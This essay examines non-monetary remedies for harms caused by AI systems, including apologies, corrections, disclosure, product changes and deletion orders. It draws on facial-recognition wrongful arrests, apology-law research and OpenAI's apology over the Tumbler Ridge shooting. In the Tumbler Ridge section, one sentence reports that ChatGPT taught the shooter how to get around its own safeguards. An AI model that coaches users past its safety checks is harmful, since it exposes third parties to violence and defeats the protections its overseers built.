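# Non-monetary remedies for harms caused by AI systems: apology, correction, disclosure, product changes and model deletion

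## What non-monetary remedies are and how often they follow AI harm

A non-monetary remedy is any response to a harm other than a payment to the person harmed or a fine. When an AI system defames someone, points police to the wrong suspect or contributes to an injury, the people responsible for the system can apologise, correct the falsehood, publish what happened, change the product, or delete the data and the model. Courts and regulators can order some of these remedies, and companies also offer them voluntarily or to end a lawsuit.

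The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, suggests what money does not repair. In 2025 she spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a system that searches billions of pictures scraped from the internet, and it returned Lipps as a possible suspect. Fargo detectives pursued that lead, wrongly assuming that West Fargo police had also sent in the surveillance photographs. Bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and she was released on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. The match may not account for all of the delay, because part of her detention in Tennessee was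 spent resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). In September 2026 she sued the city and a detective. She wants $10 million from the city, which denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

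Full damages would let Lipps replace her car, but they would not clear her name. The authorities dismissed the charges "without prejudice", so they may file them again, and no official has declared that she had no part in the frauds. Her lawyer told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that his side had asked for such a declaration and an admission of wrongdoing but had received neither, and that there had been "no formal retraction of the cloud of suspicion". At a press conference about the case in March, the police chief apologised to the community (MPR News, *Fargo-Moorhead News*, 2026), but he declined to apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open.

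### The five remedies

In a full apology, the speaker accepts responsibility for the harm, while in a partial apology the speaker only expresses sympathy. It also matters whom the speaker addresses, as the Fargo press conference showed.

A correction, known in data protection law as rectification, replaces or withdraws a false statement. For Lipps, it would be a written finding that she was not involved. For someone falsely described as a criminal in a chatbot's answers, it would be a change to the chatbot's future answers about that person.

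Disclosure means making the harm and its causes public. It may be an incident report, a notice to the people affected or a publication order, which requires a court's judgment to be published, usually at the losing party's expense.

A product change is anything that alters, restricts or withdraws the system. Product changes range in severity from output filters, which are software that blocks or alters a model's output without changing the model, to recalls and shutdowns.

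Deletion means destroying data and, in its stronger form, the models built from it. A legal order to destroy both is a deletion order, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, has obtained several.

Deleting a photograph from a company's files does not change any model the company has already trained on it. Developers build models from training data, which are examples such as photographs or web pages. During training, software makes many small adjustments to a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples well. After that, the weights determine what the model outputs, whether or not the developer keeps the examples. To remove the photograph's influence on the model, the developer has to destroy the weights, train again without the photograph, or attempt unlearning,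 which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data. A face-search system typically has both a trained model and a store of pictures to compare faces with, and a person might reasonably want to be removed from both.

Injured people tend to ask for several of these remedies together. In April 2026 the civil-liberties group ACLU (2026) wrote to police on behalf of Kimberlee Williams. She had spent more than five months in jail in Maryland, a state she had never been to before, after a wrong face match. The letter asked police to identify the failures, apologise publicly and change the policy.

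### Three routes, and what backs each

A court judgment has the strongest backing. A judge who grants an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, can punish disobedience with fines and sometimes jail. But the injured person must first win her case and persuade the judge that the law allows the order she wants.

Regulators can act without any injured person bringing a case. Many of their cases end in a consent order, which a company accepts to close the matter, usually without admitting fault. If the company breaks the terms, it faces further penalties. The FTC's case against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, a scandal about the misuse of users' personal data, ended with a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order. The FTC also banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes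 both cases in its analysis. The weakness of this route for injured people is that the regulator chooses the terms and decides whether to enforce them.

The remaining route is agreement or voluntary action. A settlement is a contract, so if the other side ignores it, a claimant would ordinarily have to sue for breach. The parties can strengthen it by giving a court power to supervise it. Robert Williams got such a settlement after Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in 2020, when software had matched his old driving-licence photograph to footage of a watch thief. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), he at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy. He sued when he did not get them. More than three years later, he had $300,000 (Insurance Journal, *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case*, 2024) and rules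 on when officers may use face matches, how they run line-ups and what they must tell defence lawyers. A federal court can monitor and enforce the rules for four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the police also agreed to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they had used the technology, and to notify a prosecutor if an arrest was made without independent evidence. Williams did not get what he wanted most, which was an end to the technology's use in Detroit.

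Local reporting by BridgeDetroit credits the settlement with changes in policy and procedure. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches have fallen 91% since 2023. That figure warrants some caution because it appears in a summary written by software. It also measures the decline from before the settlement, and by then the police chief had already demanded evidence besides a match, after an earlier complaint from a woman arrested while eight months pregnant. The settlement may have done more to sustain the decline than to start it.

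An organization that acts purely voluntarily has only its reputation to lose if it reverses course. Fargo's police chief announced that his officers would stop using West Fargo's system and that a commander would review all facial recognition identifications monthly, but a successor could drop both measures. Companies that withdraw a feature likewise need not explain the decision or keep to it, and Xiao and colleagues warn that similar functions may return in modified form.

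### The UN's forms of reparation

International human rights law already names what a wrongdoer may owe besides money. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), adopted in December 2005, lists five forms of reparation. Restitution returns the victim to the original situation, for instance by restoring liberty, a job or property. Compensation pays for damage that can be assessed in economic terms. Rehabilitation provides medical and psychological care, along with legal and social services. Satisfaction covers varied measures, including stopping a continuing violation, public apology and commemoration. Guarantees of non-repetition are reforms meant to prevent further violations, such as police training, codes of conduct (including for businesses) and changes in the law.

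| Remedy | Form of reparation | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Satisfaction | Public apology that acknowledges the facts and accepts responsibility |
| Correction | Satisfaction, sometimes restitution | Official declaration or judicial decision restoring dignity, reputation and rights |
| Disclosure | Satisfaction | Verification of the facts and full public disclosure, unless this would harm the victim further |
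| Product change | Guarantees of non-repetition | Codes of conduct, training and reform |
| Deletion | Satisfaction or guarantees of non-repetition | Ending a continuing violation; preventing another |

A partial apology would not meet the provision on apology. Deletion is harder to classify. Removing a person's picture from a face-search database ends an ongoing harm, which the Assembly counted as a form of satisfaction. Destroying a model so that nobody can run it again looks more like a guarantee of non-repetition. Neither is quite restitution, although the person regains some control over her image.

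Nobody can sue a chatbot company under this document. Its preamble limits it to gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war, and states that it creates no new legal obligations. Most of its duties fall on states. It is still useful for classifying remedies, and because it treats apology and disclosure, where the circumstances call for them, as part of full reparation alongside compensation. The Assembly also addressed enforcement, where voluntary remedies are weakest, by asking states to provide effective ways to enforce reparation judgments, including those against private parties.

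### Deterrence and restoration

Remedies serve two aims, restoration and deterrence. Restoration means returning a harmed person, as far as possible, to the position, reputation or standing they had before. Deterrence means that developers take more care beforehand because they expect a penalty for causing harm. Repairing a system under a court order is compliance rather than deterrence, but the prospect of such an order can lead that developer to take more care earlier, or lead other companies to do so.

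Lipps's lawsuit pursues both aims. Her complaint, quoted by ABC News, seeks to "repair what has been broken", and her lawyer told Ratanpal that it could also "send a message to other departments". A remedy can serve one aim without the other. Fargo's new rules may protect future suspects but do nothing for Lipps, while a sincere private letter might mean a good deal to her without making any other police force more careful. Xiao and colleagues argue that systemic changes cannot replace direct redress to the people harmed, which seems right, and the reverse is also true.

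### How often each response follows

The most detailed count so far comes from Xiao and colleagues, who took all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. Three researchers read the entries and noted who did what after each incident. They picked out 671 incidents with some tangible result beyond words, drew 200 of these at random, and sorted the responses into ten types. They found no new types when they coded another 20 incidents.

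They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for the ten types in all 1,060 incidents. The model first extracted each action and the party behind it from the incident summary and linked news articles, then labeled each type as present or absent and cited evidence. To test the model's accuracy, the researchers coded 200 cases by hand, 20 for each type, half positive and half negative. The human coders agreed with one another 93% of the time on actions and 90% on who had acted. The model's labels matched the human labels 87% of the time on actions and 79% on who had acted.

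| Response | Incidents | Share | Most frequent actor | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) | 85% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) | 80% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) | 95% |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) | 90% |
| Fine, ban, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) | 95% |
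| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) | 80% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) | 85% |
| Law or policy change | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) | 95% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) | 80% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) | 85% |

One incident can appear in several rows. AI companies issued statements far more often than they did anything else, and more than four times as often as they changed a design, recalled a product or paid compensation. The people harmed appear almost entirely as protesters and plaintiffs. Affected users began 84 cases and affected non-users 27, compared with 44 by advocacy groups and 23 by regulators. These counts contradict the paper's discussion, where Xiao and colleagues write that regulators and advocacy groups start lawsuits more often than those directly affected.

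The ten types fall under four goals. About 54% of incidents involved acknowledgment (outcry or statements), 47% attribution (investigations or lawsuits), 28% reform and 15% remedy. "Remedy" here means punishment or compensation, so the 15% excludes design changes and discontinuations, which are both non-monetary remedies in the ordinary sense. The paper classifies removals and recalls inconsistently. It discusses them under remedy, but the 28% for reform adds up only if they count as reform, because the other three types in that group total 238 incidents, or 22%.

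The smaller counts are also less certain than they appear. For compensation, the model was right on 16 of 20 test cases, and the paper does not report whether the four errors were misses or false alarms. If all four were misses, the model caught six in ten compensation cases, and the true number would be nearer 110 than 65. If they were false alarms, it could be well below 65. Errors of that size would not change the broad ordering, in which talk is most common and withdrawal least common, but they might change the ranking among removals, design changes and fines.

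A larger problem is that AIAAIC relies mainly on press reports, which favour famous cases and miss private settlements, quiet fixes and anything that happened after reporters lost interest. Xiao and colleagues' paper records that Air Canada promised to update a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about a refund, while *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) records that the airline suspended it. Both may be true at different dates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also lists as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and a percentage of incidents depends on the answer. The cut-off is already old, too. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025 in a separate collection, the AI Incident Database, up from 233 in 2024.

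Nobody measured whether the responses worked, either. A design change counts the same whether it ended the problem or moved it elsewhere. An investigation counts even if its findings are never fully published, as with the design-software company Figma's review of an AI feature suspected of copying designs. The 541 statements are the least informative. They include Air Canada's promise, but also Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash, and the startup Moodbeam's defence of its workplace mood monitor.

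Popchanovska and colleagues partly separated these. They used a later model, GPT-5-mini, on 9,705 news articles from three incident collections, found some response in about 6,900 of them, and labelled court action, regulators' measures and outright denial separately. Because they counted articles, a notorious case can count many times, and their totals are a poor measure of how often a harm leads to a given response. Neither study gives a count of apologies, because Popchanovska and colleagues had no label for them and Xiao and colleagues grouped them with denials.

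## What an apology does to the injured person and to a lawsuit

*Apologies and Legal Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2003) collects definitions of an apology from sociologists, psychologists and lawyers. The definitions vary in length but share most of their elements: naming the wrong, accepting responsibility for it, offering to repair the damage and promising not to do it again. Injured people often want an explanation as well. In a 1994 survey of people taking legal action against doctors, which Robbennolt cites, 37% said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology.

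In a complete apology to Angela Lipps, Fargo police would say that they had the wrong woman jailed and that their own failures led to it. They would explain how another department's face match became the basis of their case, offer the written declaration she has asked for, and set out new rules.

The psychologists Steven Scher and John Darley found that four parts of an apology each improved people's view of a wrongdoer: accepting responsibility, expressing remorse, promising to do better and offering repair. The largest improvement came from giving any apology instead of none.

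The part of an apology that matters most in law is accepting responsibility. "I am sorry that I hurt you" is a full apology because it accepts responsibility, while "I am sorry that you are hurt" is only a partial one. Governments also care about this difference. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the United States expressed sympathy for the death of the Chinese pilot, while China demanded an apology that took responsibility.

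### Full and partial apologies in experiments

Robbennolt tested whether the difference affects settlements. She asked 145 university staff to imagine that a cyclist from their neighbourhood had hit them and broken their arm badly enough that it needed surgery. The cyclist had been riding fast and reaching for a water bottle. Everyone received the same settlement offer, which covered their out-of-pocket costs, but what the cyclist said varied.

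| What the cyclist offered | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial apology | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full apology | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

These figures are weak evidence that a full apology settles cases, though people often cite them as proof. The three groups in the table had only 63 members in total, because the rest of the sample also heard about different legal rules. The gap between 52% and 73% is therefore about five people, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Robbennolt analysed all the groups that had received an apology, she found no significant difference in settlement between full and partial apologies. In a second experiment, with 361 people, the severity of the injury had a significant effect on whether people would settle, but apologies did not.

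The effect on how participants saw the cyclist was much clearer and appeared in both experiments. After a full apology, they thought the cyclist more moral, more regretful and more likely to be careful in future, and they were readier to forgive. In the first experiment, they also thought the offer made up for their injuries better, rating it an average of 3.6 on a five-point scale after a full apology, compared with 2.5 after none and 2.4 after a partial one.

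Robbennolt's second experiment varied how badly the pedestrian was hurt and how clearly the cyclist was at fault, and it showed that a partial apology can do harm. When the injury was severe, participants blamed a cyclist who offered only sympathy more than one who said nothing. When the evidence of fault was strong, they also expected that cyclist to be less careful in future. Sympathy did help when the injury was minor or the fault unclear, which makes sense because people are less likely to expect a confession from someone who may not be at fault.

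In a later experiment, reported in *Apologies and Settlement Levers*, Robbennolt (2006) asked 556 people to imagine they were potential plaintiffs and state how much money they would hope for, what they would consider fair and the least they would take. Apologies generally lowered their demands, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau, and those that accepted fault had more effect than those that only expressed sympathy. An apology may therefore help a case settle by changing what the injured person asks for, even if it does not lead them to accept the first offer. The participants were only imagining their injuries, though, and did not have hospital bills or lawyers.

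### An apology as evidence

Even if full apologies work better, companies hesitate to give them, usually because an apology can become evidence against them. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, but US rules make an exception for a party's own words. A claimant can therefore quote a developer's "this was our fault" to help prove that the developer was at fault.

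Federal Rule of Evidence 408 keeps statements made in settlement talks from being used to prove liability, and many states protect what people say in mediation. Neither rule helps a company that apologises on the day of the accident, before any dispute exists. Even an apology covered by Rule 408 may be admitted for some other purposes.

It is unclear how much an apology adds to a defendant's legal risk. When Robbennolt reviewed the research in 2003, she knew of no study of whether apologies make civil juries more likely to find a defendant liable. One set of mock-jury experiments had looked at damages, with mixed results. In one of them, jurors awarded higher damages against a doctor who had shown remorse both after the injury and at trial. If other evidence already proves fault, an admission adds little to the risk.

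Lawyers and insurers have nonetheless tended to advise silence. One lawyer quoted by Robbennolt had represented a mother whose son was fatally injured in an accident. The man responsible tearfully acknowledged his part only after the case was under way. He and his company said they had wanted to speak earlier but their insurer had forbidden it. The lawyer believed the mother would never have sued if she had heard the acknowledgment during the month her son was dying.

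### Laws that protect apologies

Apology laws are meant to remove this risk by keeping apologies out of evidence. They differ in whom they cover and whether they protect an admission of fault.

| Law | Who can use it | Sympathy | Admission of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (1986) | Anyone, after an accident | Protected | Not clearly addressed |
| California (2000), Florida (2001) | Anyone, after an accident | Protected | Admissible |
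| Colorado (2003) | Health-care providers | Protected | Protected |
| British Columbia (2006) | Anyone, in almost any civil matter | Protected | Protected |
| Hong Kong (2017) | Anyone, in most non-criminal proceedings | Protected | Protected, with an exception for some statements of fact |

The notes to California's statute give the example of a driver who says, "I'm sorry you were hurt, the accident was all my fault." A court must exclude the first half of the sentence but may admit the second. The law therefore protects a partial apology, which Robbennolt found could backfire after a serious injury, but allows the admission of fault in a full apology to be used as evidence.

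Most American apology laws do little for AI developers. According to Ho and Liu's *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), 36 states had such a law by January 2009, but only six of the laws reached beyond health care: those of California, Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Texas and Washington. These six typically cover sympathy for the pain, suffering or death of someone "involved in an accident", which fits a driverless car crash better than a chatbot's false claim that someone is a criminal. Several states, including Florida and Texas, give defendants in defamation cases a different incentive to apologize by letting them cite an apology as a reason to reduce damages.

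British Columbia's Apology Act is far broader. It defines an apology as words or acts of regret or sympathy, whether or not they admit fault. Courts may not treat an apology as an admission or consider it when deciding who was liable. The Act also stops an insurer from cancelling cover because a customer apologised, which deals with the problem the mother's lawyer described. It would apply in the province's courts to something like OpenAI's letter to Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. It might not help in California, where judges ordinarily follow their own rules of evidence.

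Hong Kong's Apology Ordinance, in force since December 2017, also protects admissions and insurance cover. It expressly protects facts stated in an apology, such as "our engineers had switched off the filter", but a court or tribunal may admit them as evidence in an exceptional case, for instance where no other evidence is available, if that would be just and equitable. This exception matters for AI because often only the developer knows why a system failed. Without the exception, a company could admit the decisive fact in an apology and leave the claimant with no other way to prove it. However, the exception may also lead a cautious company to leave that fact out of its apology.

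### Is a protected apology too cheap?

Critics think these laws destroy the value of the apologies they are meant to encourage. The lawyer Lee Taft, whose argument Robbennolt sets out, holds that a real apology is an admission made in full knowledge of its consequences, and that removing the consequences removes its moral content. Jonathan Cohen, a legal scholar who favours more apologies, concedes that "I'm sorry" may sound empty if the speaker will not risk paying for it.

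Economists have a similar worry, which they can state more exactly. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, model a customer who has had a bad experience and does not know whether the company is untrustworthy or merely unlucky. The company gains from apologising if

π × [F(b₁) − F(b₀)] > κ

Here π is the profit from keeping the customer and κ is the cost of the apology. The customer's belief that the company is trustworthy is b₁ after an apology and b₀ without one, and F gives the chance that a customer with a given belief will stay. If κ is close to zero, every company apologises, whether or not it is trustworthy. The customer then learns nothing from the apology, so b₁ is no higher than b₀ and the apology doesn't make the customer more likely to stay. When apologising costs something, trustworthy companies are more likely to find it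 worthwhile, because their customers will stay longer once they learn what the company is like.

Cohen replies that people would rather have a protected apology than none, which is what they usually get. Robbennolt's experiments give this some support. She told some participants that the cyclist knew the apology could not be used in court, and told others that it could be. Participants thought the protected apology was more likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit, but they rated it no less sincere and no less sufficient, and they were no less willing to settle. In her scenarios, at least, recipients valued a full apology that could not be used in court more than an expression of sympathy. However, a company's communications department may not feel the embarrassment that a neighbour may feel when saying "it was all my fault", even in a protected apology.

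### Do apology laws prevent lawsuits?

Legislatures passed these laws mainly to reduce malpractice claims, and the two main attempts to measure the result disagree.

Ho and Liu used a federal database of malpractice payments to compare how claims changed in states that adopted an apology law with how they changed over the same years in states that had not. After a law passed, the number of paid claims rose by 14–15% and total payouts by 20–27%. Ho and Liu argue that these increases mostly reflect faster settlement rather than a failure of the laws. A claim enters the database only when someone pays it, so if cases settle sooner, more of the recent ones will already have appeared.

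The breakdown by injury supports this reading. The rise came from deaths and major permanent injuries, which usually take years to settle. Among minor injuries, which settle fast enough for the data to capture most of them, paid claims fell by 16–18%. Severe cases closed 19–20% faster, and their average payment fell by $58,000 to $73,000. In the few states with the oldest laws, the long-run effect on the number of claims was roughly zero, or perhaps slightly negative.

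McMichael and Van Horn, with Kip Viscusi, found much worse results for apology laws in *Sorry Is Never Enough* (2019). They used eight years of a national insurer's claims against 90% of the doctors in one unnamed specialty. Apology laws had no substantial effect for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for the others they raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Advisory Board (2019) reported that a claim against a non-surgeon was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit in a state with an apology law.

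More than half of the claims in the insurer's files ended without a payment. Ho and Liu's database leaves out such claims, so they could not have seen whether apology laws led to more failed lawsuits. The insurer's data are therefore better for judging whether the laws prevent lawsuits, although they cover only one specialty, which may not represent medicine as a whole.

*The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) offers a plausible explanation for the split between surgeons and other doctors. Surgical patients tend to know when something has gone wrong. If they already suspect an error, an apology can only change how they feel about it. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may think the illness just got worse, and so learn of the error from the apology. She cannot use the apology in court, but she can hire a lawyer and look for evidence that she can use. Ho and Liu had recognised this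 possibility in their theory, but they judged that their results fitted the more favourable account.

McMichael then looked for effects on treatment in records of 1.6 million hospital stays by heart-attack patients. If apology laws made doctors less afraid of being sued, doctors should have ordered less precautionary care. Instead, patients stayed in hospital longer after the laws passed, with no sign of benefit. McMichael concludes that doctors should not apologise without training.

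That advice goes further than the evidence, because these researchers studied laws without observing any apologies, and assumed that the laws led to more of them. Vanderbilt University (2017), describing an earlier version of the insurer study, acknowledged that the researchers could not know how many doctors had apologised. The insurer study also concentrated on laws that protect only expressions of sympathy. Such laws may have led to more partial apologies after serious injuries, when Robbennolt found partial apologies least welcome. Hospitals that combined apologies with a policy of disclosing errors have reported lower costs, but they chose to do so and may have differed from other hospitals in other ways.

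### Can a court order an apology?

Apology laws only help people who are willing to apologise. Whether a judge can make an unwilling defendant do so depends on the country.

Chinese courts can order a defendant to apologise. Article 179 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, lists a formal apology among the forms of civil liability, along with compensation and the restoration of reputation. If the defendant refuses, Article 1000 lets the court publish an announcement or the judgment and charge the defendant for it. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered companies to apologise to a voice actor whose recordings were used without her consent to make an AI voice product.

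Japan's Civil Code does not mention apologies, but Article 723 allows courts to order suitable measures to restore a defamed person's reputation. In 1956 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring an election candidate to publish an apology in newspapers for accusing a rival of corruption. The candidate argued that the order violated freedom of conscience. The majority disagreed, because the notice only stated the truth and expressed regret.

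South Korea's Civil Act has a similar provision, and in 1991 the Constitutional Court held that judges could not use it to order apologies. The Court reasoned that forcing people to express remorse they did not feel violated their freedom of conscience. The case involved a newspaper publisher, and the Court added that an order against a company in effect compels the conscience of the person who represents it. It also pointed to less intrusive ways to restore a reputation, such as a retraction or publication of the judgment at the defendant's expense.

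American courts would probably reach the Korean result on free speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag, and in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court has never ruled on an ordered apology in a civil case, and judges have sometimes made an apology a condition of probation for convicted offenders. Still, someone who sues an American AI company is unlikely to win an apology at trial. A settlement in which the company agrees to the wording is more realistic. US courts also have more room to require factual statements than expressions of regret, so a correction or a notice is easier to obtain.

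The value of an ordered apology to the person who receives it is uncertain. Robbennolt's participants cared little that an apology carried no legal risk for the cyclist, but in every scenario the cyclist chose to apologize without being ordered to. An apology ordered by a Chinese or Japanese court may matter mostly because it publicly confirms that the claimant was right, which a published judgment would also do.

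### Apologising to thousands of strangers

Few of these studies resemble a technology company writing to its users. The closest is Halperin and colleagues' 2017 field experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders. Riders entered the experiment after an unusually late trip, typically one that ran 10 to 15 minutes beyond the estimate. Uber had reason to care, since riders who had very late trips later spent 5–10% less than similar riders whose trips were on time.

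An hour after the late trip, Uber emailed everyone in the experiment except a control group. The apologies came in three versions. One acknowledged that the trip had fallen short, one said that the bad estimate was "our fault", and one promised that Uber was working to do better. Half of the riders also got a $5 coupon, including a group whose email contained no apology. The researchers then tracked spending for 84 days.

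Without a coupon, none of the three apologies had a significant effect on riders' spending in the first week, after adjustment for differences between riders, and over time the effect turned negative. Riders who received only the promise spent about 1.6% less over 56 days than riders who received no email. A coupon raised first-week spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting its cost to Uber, and it worked about as well with or without an apology. The coupon had a larger effect after a bad trip than a similar one sent at random. In a separate experiment at Via, another ride company, an apology without a coupon also had no significant effect.

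In a smaller part of the experiment, some riders who had a second or third late trip received another apology each time, while others did not. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. A third one reduced spending, compared with riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think customers hear an apology as a promise, so another late ride also counts as a broken promise.

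These results may understate what an apology can do. Only about 30% of riders opened the emails, so the effect on those who read one was probably larger than the average effect. None of the three texts printed in the paper contains the word "sorry". The harm was also trivial, and several of the researchers worked for Uber at the time, which may explain why they measured revenue rather than whether riders felt better.

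The finding about repetition is the most likely to apply to AI companies. A chatbot that has invented a criminal record for someone may do so again after its developer apologises, because an apology does not change the model. If Halperin and colleagues are right about broken promises, a company should have some way of preventing an error before it promises that the error will not recur. Apologies made only in words probably have a weak effect for AI companies too, at least after small failures that affect paying customers.

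The coupon result is less likely to transfer to serious harm, partly because many people injured by AI systems are not customers. Lipps had no account with Clearview AI, and a $5 discount on a future search would be insulting. Robbennolt's experiments are a better guide for someone in her position, or for the activist Robby Starbuck, who received an apology from Meta. In those experiments, a full apology worked better than sympathy when the injury was severe and the fault clear. But the cyclist who apologised was an acquaintance speaking personally, and none of these studies tested whether "it was our fault" has the same effect coming from a corporation's lawyers.

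The malpractice research suggests that an apology could also prompt lawsuits by revealing the harm. People may never learn that software rejected their job application by mistake or put their photograph in front of a detective. If a company writes to thousands of such people to apologise, many of them will learn for the first time that they have something to sue over. Even a law as broad as British Columbia's would not remove that risk, because it keeps the apology out of evidence but does not stop the recipients from looking for other proof.

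## Apologies given by AI companies and by chatbots

In 2026, the chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge. Sam Altman wrote to the town because OpenAI had not warned police about a user who went on to kill eight people there.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for conversations about gun violence. Some staff wanted to consider telling the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), their superiors ruled this out because they did not think the danger was "credible and imminent", which was OpenAI's test for a referral. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

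On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

The two sides dispute who made the June decision and why. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team in charge of public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this in a statement to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. He said the head of that team took no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. The dispute affects what OpenAI should apologise for, since misjudging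 a hard case is a lesser wrong than keeping quiet to protect the company's image.

OpenAI gave its fullest early explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning in the account. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. She promised further work on the criteria, a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local support for users in distress, and better detection of banned users who return. In early March, Altman also agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standards, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon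 meeting*.

By then Altman had promised British Columbia's premier, David Eby, a public apology. He had not issued one by 9 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The day before the apology appeared, the town's mayor said he did not know when to expect it. The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published Altman's letter of apology in full on 24 April, ten weeks after the shooting. Altman said he had waited to give the community time to grieve.

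"I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote, referring to the account banned in June. He offered condolences, acknowledged words could never be enough, and repeated a commitment to work with governments to prevent a similar tragedy.

The letter is more than a partial apology, because Altman named something OpenAI had failed to do. But he did not say the decision was wrong or explain it, and he offered the families no help and named no specific reform. The explanation and the reforms were in O'Leary's letter to the minister, so a resident who read only the apology would not have learned that OpenAI now thought such an account should be reported to the police.

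Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala was catastrophically injured in the attack, asked Altman whether he had used ChatGPT to write his apology letter. She called the letter "empty, soulless" and wrote, "We do not accept it," according to CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

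### The lawsuits after the letter

The Associated Press (2026) reported that Gebala's parents had already sued in March. Five days after the letter appeared, Gebala and the families of other victims filed seven lawsuits in California. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn the authorities and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, expects to ask a jury for more than US$1 billion, but says the main goal is to get "a dangerous product off market". In September another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

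British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking to recover its costs and obtain a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained to Weichel (2026) that the company would not give the province Van Rootselaar's conversations, in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Some of the conversations, which a journalist made public, show that ChatGPT taught her how to get around its own safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Altman's letter had mentioned only the failure to call the police.

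OpenAI had admitted in February that it knew about the account, so its letter of apology contained almost nothing new for potential plaintiffs. It would therefore be wrong to blame the letter for the lawsuits, though it clearly did not placate the plaintiffs either.

The letter's value as evidence may depend on where the cases are heard. British Columbia's Apology Act would limit its use as evidence there, but the families sued in California, partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The province later sued there too, and its complaint cites Altman's apology. OpenAI has asked the American judge to send the lawsuits to Canada, arguing that the witnesses and much of the evidence are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). If the families then had to sue in British Columbia, the Act would protect OpenAI again.

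### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

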